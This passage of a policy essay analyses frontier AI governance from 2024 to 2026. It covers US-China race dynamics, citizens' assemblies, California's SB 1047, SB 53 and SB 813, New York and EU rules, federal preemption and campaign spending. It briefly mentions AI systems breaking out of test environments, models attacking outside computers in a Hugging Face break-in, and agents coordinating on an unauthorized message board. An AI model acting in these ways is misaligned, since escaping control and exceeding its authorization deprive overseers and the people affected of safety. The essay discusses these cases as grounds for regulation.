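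Assurance fails if racing alone is the best outcome. If the 3 in the table were a 5, racing would bring a country a higher payoff whether or not its rival paced. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and even a country that knew its rival would pace would race to get the 5. To prevent this, an agreement would need penalties. A 2-point penalty for racing while the rival paces would bring the payoff back down to 3, and assurance could work again.

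Landemore's August plan includes penalties, such as exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for computing power and chips. These might deter a medium-sized country, but they are weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips, and China, which already faces American restrictions on buying them.

### Which payoffs do governments see?

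The dispute about the kind of game is largely a dispute about how dangerous the technology is. Suppose that winning the race alone would be worth 5 if all went well and nothing if the system caused a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is *x*, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *x*) on average, which is less than the 4 from pacing together only if *x* is above 20 per cent. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, so even a government that accepted his estimate might still prefer to race on these numbers. The numbers are arbitrary, and a government that valued its citizens' survival more highly would have a different threshold.

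The behaviour of the American and Chinese governments does not show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a country may race in either. It races in a prisoner's dilemma because racing is better for it whatever its rival does, and in a stag hunt if it doubts that its rival will hold back. American chip restrictions suggest that Washington values its lead highly, although a government that expected China to race would impose them too. The incident channel and the agreement on military decisions show that both governments see some shared dangers, but not that either would give up a lead in exchange for a verified slowdown by the other.

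If one government seriously proposed a limit on training, with inspections in both countries, the other's reply would be better evidence of its preferences. ChinaTalk's hosts doubted that Chinese developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot were about to slow down, but nobody had publicly offered them or their government such a deal.

Companies may be in a different game from governments. Several of their leaders have said that they would slow down if the others did, which is what players in a stag hunt would say. Players in a prisoner's dilemma might say it too, since a promise doesn't bind them and may persuade a rival to slow down first. Domestic law could solve this problem whatever the companies' motives, because a regulator can punish a company that breaks the rule, but no one can enforce a rule on both the US and Chinese governments.

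### Can an assembly keep up?

Even if governments agreed to consult the public, the technology might change before the public had finished deliberating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Several estimates in 2026 put the doubling time of this length at about four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year assembly. If the members began by discussing a model that could do 16-hour tasks, the newest model would be able to do 128-hour tasks, or more than three working weeks of work, by the time they reported.

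The estimate is rough. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would mean a 17-fold increase in a year. The older doubling time of about seven months would mean slightly more than a threefold increase. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks of that length. And a model that can work eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous, since the earlier model may already have had the dangerous skill, or the new one may still lack it.

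Many people in the industry think there is very little time. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a conference of AI researchers, executives and activists that October. One participant who worked at an AI company compared the moment to December 2019, just before the Covid pandemic. A panel on AI systems that improve themselves opened with a scenario in which agents write most of the code early in 2027. But people who attend such conferences are not a random sample of experts, and some have predicted fast progress for years.

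Supporters of assemblies reply that panels can work quickly. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* cites ten European Citizens' Panels, with about 2,000 randomly selected members in total, and claims that such panels can reconvene fast enough to keep up with the technology. The panels show that people from many countries and languages can deliberate together, but they are weaker evidence about speed, since recruiting and briefing a new group takes months. The council that Kevin Frazier proposed in Tech Policy Press would need three months for its members' initial training alone. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it would grow by about 70 per cent before the council started work.

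The objection that assemblies are too slow assumes that companies keep training while the assembly meets. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, they would have to stop at some point and wait. The Cambridge council similarly suspended the disputed experiments in 1976 until its review board had reported. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation may even be an intentional way to slow things down just enough to reach legitimate and safe decisions. The greater difficulty is therefore that nobody can make every developer wait for an assembly.

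A standing assembly would partly avoid the problem by deciding before the emergency. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* proposes that citizens set the limits within which officials may later act quickly. They might, for instance, require a regulator to stop any training run in which a model has broken out of its test environment, and allow work to resume only after outside inspectors approve new safeguards. The regulator could then act within hours, and the assembly could later review whether the regulator had followed its instructions.

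This works best for dangers people can describe in advance. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, it was easy to write a rule against models that attack outside computers, but few people would have thought to write one about 1,000 agents cooperating on an unauthorized message board. The assembly would therefore need some general conditions, such as a duty to stop when a model does something its developers cannot explain. Such conditions leave more to the judgment of officials, who would also need legal authority to stop a company. Only a legislature can give them that authority.

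## Frontier AI laws, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have let courts block the release of some frontier models, but the governor vetoed it. The laws California and New York adopted afterwards mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents. By December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and was still debating whether states could keep their own.

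### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. This threshold for harm is far below Bostrom's 1.2 billion deaths, so the bill covered many disasters that would not make a technology a black ball.

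Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The public would have seen a redacted copy of the plan, and the state's Attorney General could have asked for the full version.

Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. The same rules would have applied when a company used a model in its own business, except for training and evaluation. They would have covered OpenAI employees' ordinary work with Astra in the weeks before its launch.

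Even so, nobody would have had to approve the training or the release. The developer would have judged the risk itself. It would have had up to 30 days after first using or releasing the model to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, but would often have learned the details only after the model was in use.

The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the computing threshold. Seven seats were for people with particular backgrounds, such as AI safety, cybersecurity or the AI industry, and a Senate committee could appoint anyone to the other two. Residents would have had a say only through the politicians who made the appointments.

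### The veto

According to the page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the California Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could make the public feel safer than it was. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

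The first objection has some force. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum, so it could not have extended the bill to a cheap model that was good at designing pathogens. However, this was a reason to widen the bill. The objection about settings is weaker, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

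CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

### What survived in SB 53 and SB 813

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It had passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025). SB 1047 used the same threshold, so Newsom was evidently willing to regulate developers based on training compute when the duties were lighter.

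Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The chaptered text gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which check AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 813 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | None |
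| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Not required |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Not required | Not required |
| Release despite unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required | Voluntary |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No new duty |
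| Liability and penalties | Damages, injunctions, and up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | No new penalties; an audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's duties to publish and report but dropped the power to block a release. For a model that cost $1 billion in computation, SB 1047's penalty could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones, though only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

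SB 53 still lets the Attorney General penalize a large company that does not follow its own published plan. But the company writes the plan and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So the law would not have prevented Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its pledge to pause. Large developers must also report to the state on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which is useful because such risks can arise before release.

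According to Plural Policy's summary, SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A Californian city could therefore hold hearings on AI like those in Cambridge, but it could not adopt such a rule based on the findings.

The Senate first passed SB 813 in January 2026 by 31 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. In August the Assembly passed an amended version by 67 to 6, and the Senate accepted the amendments without opposition. An earlier version would have set up a state commission to publish safety standards, as a paper by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains. The final law states that no developer has to hire a verification organization to build or use AI. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety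 Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the framework voluntary.

Voluntary checks may still be useful, since a company can use one to reassure customers or defend itself in court. The law lets the company pay for the assessment but forbids any payment that depends on the result. Independence is difficult in other ways too. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

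### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee them, but they will not need its permission to train or release a model. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, which neither California's SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act requires.

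The European Union gave its regulator more power. The European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk, or restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

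The Commission can therefore bar a finished model from the European market, which no American state regulator can do under the laws described here. But providers do not need its approval before release, and the Act exempts most research and development before a model reaches the market. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this during training. The Commission could not stop an American company from finishing the model and using it in the United States, or recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

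### Should federal law replace state law?

AI companies have sought preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because one national standard would be easier to follow. Preemption could also remove state rules they dislike. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

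President Trump then tried to achieve something similar with an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the lawyer Alan Butler's reply that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

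Butler is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but political and legal pressure can discourage states from legislating. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

In Utah, a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary four months later, with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

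A House draft that June, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have suspended state laws for three years. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If the length of tasks that AI can do keeps doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in three years. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold.

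In July the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reports.

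On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed a major change called "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte had not agreed to this by 1 December. Trahan also wanted disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her office had not published the full text, and bills from the old Congress expire when the new one meets in January.

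### A licence, a ban or a promise

The FRONTIER Act's summary does not list a duty to obtain a licence. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 came closer to requiring one. It would have prohibited companies from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in tests run by the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill did not require the system to pass the tests, and Congress did not enact it. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, but this had not led to a law by early December.

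Federal officials can sometimes block a model without a new law, as they did in June when they used export controls against Anthropic's models. But Congress wrote those controls to keep technology from foreigners, and they provide no regular way to judge whether a model is safe for Americans. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for explicit authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

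The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, gives nobody that authority. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise them. The accord was quicker to agree than a statute, and an auditor might notice a problem that the company had missed. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could ignore its auditor's advice without breaking any law.

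### Campaign money in 2026

Two networks of political groups, both with money from the AI industry, spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that override state laws, and Public First wanted stronger safeguards. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which relied partly on the groups' own numbers.

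| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

Spending totals differ because people count different things. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from federal election records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. It also reports that, by late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

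Leading the Future's 41 victories are therefore poor evidence of influence, since it often backed people who were almost certain to win. Its most famous success, the defeat of Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in New York, is also inconclusive. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, but Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

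In South Carolina the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham lost despite more than $4 million from Leading the Future's network. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline", but Democrats did well nationally, so her loss does not show how much AI mattered. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that anger over data centres helped Democrats in important races. According to Stan, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes could slow local construction, but did not limit what companies could train elsewhere.

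Money might influence politicians without changing who wins, because legislators may avoid a bill that could attract hostile advertising. But it might also fail to influence them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. A better test of influence would be whether legislators' votes changed more after the spending than the votes of similar legislators whom neither network had supported or attacked.

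### Getting a law through Congress

The election gave Democrats a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support an AI law even if every Democrat did. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in a full Senate and 290 in a full House. A company opposing regulation therefore has to persuade far fewer people than a campaigner seeking it.

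Congress also has to decide who should do the work. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI in order to protect their own committees' authority, according to Lau and colleagues. A new House caucus hopes to investigate serious incidents quickly with help from contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. This could give legislators better information, though a caucus cannot force a company to hand over its test results.

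Passing a law can be slow even when it has broad support. McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025, and the criteria for its voluntary assessors are due in January 2028, almost three years later. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about it, so a regulator would need standing authority before the next such warning.

### The case against legislation

Many opponents think it is too early to write detailed rules, because nobody knows which abilities will prove dangerous and a bad rule may be hard to repeal once companies and officials have adapted to it. Newsom made a version of this argument in 2024. It is persuasive against a law that prescribes one safety technique, since a better technique may soon be found, but much less so against requiring incident reports, which would help legislators learn what rules they need. Legislators also don't have to predict the exact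 danger to give officials the power to suspend a release, although officials would need a clear standard for using it.

It is harder to estimate how much these laws slow innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, calculated that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including around $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws in general, most of which have little to do with frontier models. Small companies cannot afford to train a model that costs $100 million, so most of SB 1047's direct duties would not have applied to them.

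The bill could still have affected small companies and universities indirectly. Its rules covered many modified copies of a large model, so developers would have had to consider what strangers might do with a model before releasing its weights. If some developers had stopped publishing their models as a result, small companies and universities would have lost tools that were useful for most purposes. But the bill was meant to discourage the release of models that could help people make pandemic pathogens.

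CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also warns about a patchwork of state laws. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he gives the example of child-safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Contradictory rules are a good reason to adopt a national standard, but not to abolish state rules before one exists. The frontier laws conflict less than this example suggests, since California's law, Fiefia's bill and the FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

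A federal floor would let states add stricter rules in response to new dangers, but companies might still face 50 different sets of rules. Butler proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections, so that states would have less reason to add more. Industry would probably accept a uniform law more readily if it were weak, so the argument about uniformity is partly about how strict the rules should be.

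Rivalry with China is the strongest objection to a long pause in one country. The leading Chinese open-weight models were only about 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks in 2026, so a years-long American ban might mainly change which country built the dangerous system. The objection has little force against safety plans and incident reports, which use a small part of a large company's resources. It also doesn't justify letting a company release a model that would help foreign attackers. To judge a short delay, legislators would have to compare what defenders could do in those months with the lead American companies might lose.

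### Can the law forbid research and publication?

The First Amendment protects scientific speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of orders that prevent publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information, so the courts never made a final ruling on how far the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act could restrict what private citizens write.

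In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also recognized that code performs functions, which the government may have good reasons to regulate. A model's trained parameters are less like ordinary speech, since they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument. A developer could still claim a First Amendment right to publish them, and the law on this is unsettled.

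Legislators have a stronger legal position when they regulate a training run, which is an activity that uses chips and electricity. Cambridge similarly restricted what biologists could do in a laboratory but left them free to write about it. A licence requirement for very large training runs would probably survive a court challenge more easily than a ban on papers about training methods, as long as officials did not use it to punish a company for its opinions.

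Disclosure laws can raise constitutional problems too. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. An AI company might similarly object if a state forced it to describe catastrophic risks it considers imaginary. Requirements to report facts, such as the theft of model parameters, should be easier to defend.

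A state law can be valid even if it affects the rest of the country. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states. California might likewise be able to set safety conditions for models sold there. It would find it much harder to stop someone from publishing a cheap and dangerous training method, which is closer to what Szilard has to keep secret in Bostrom's story.
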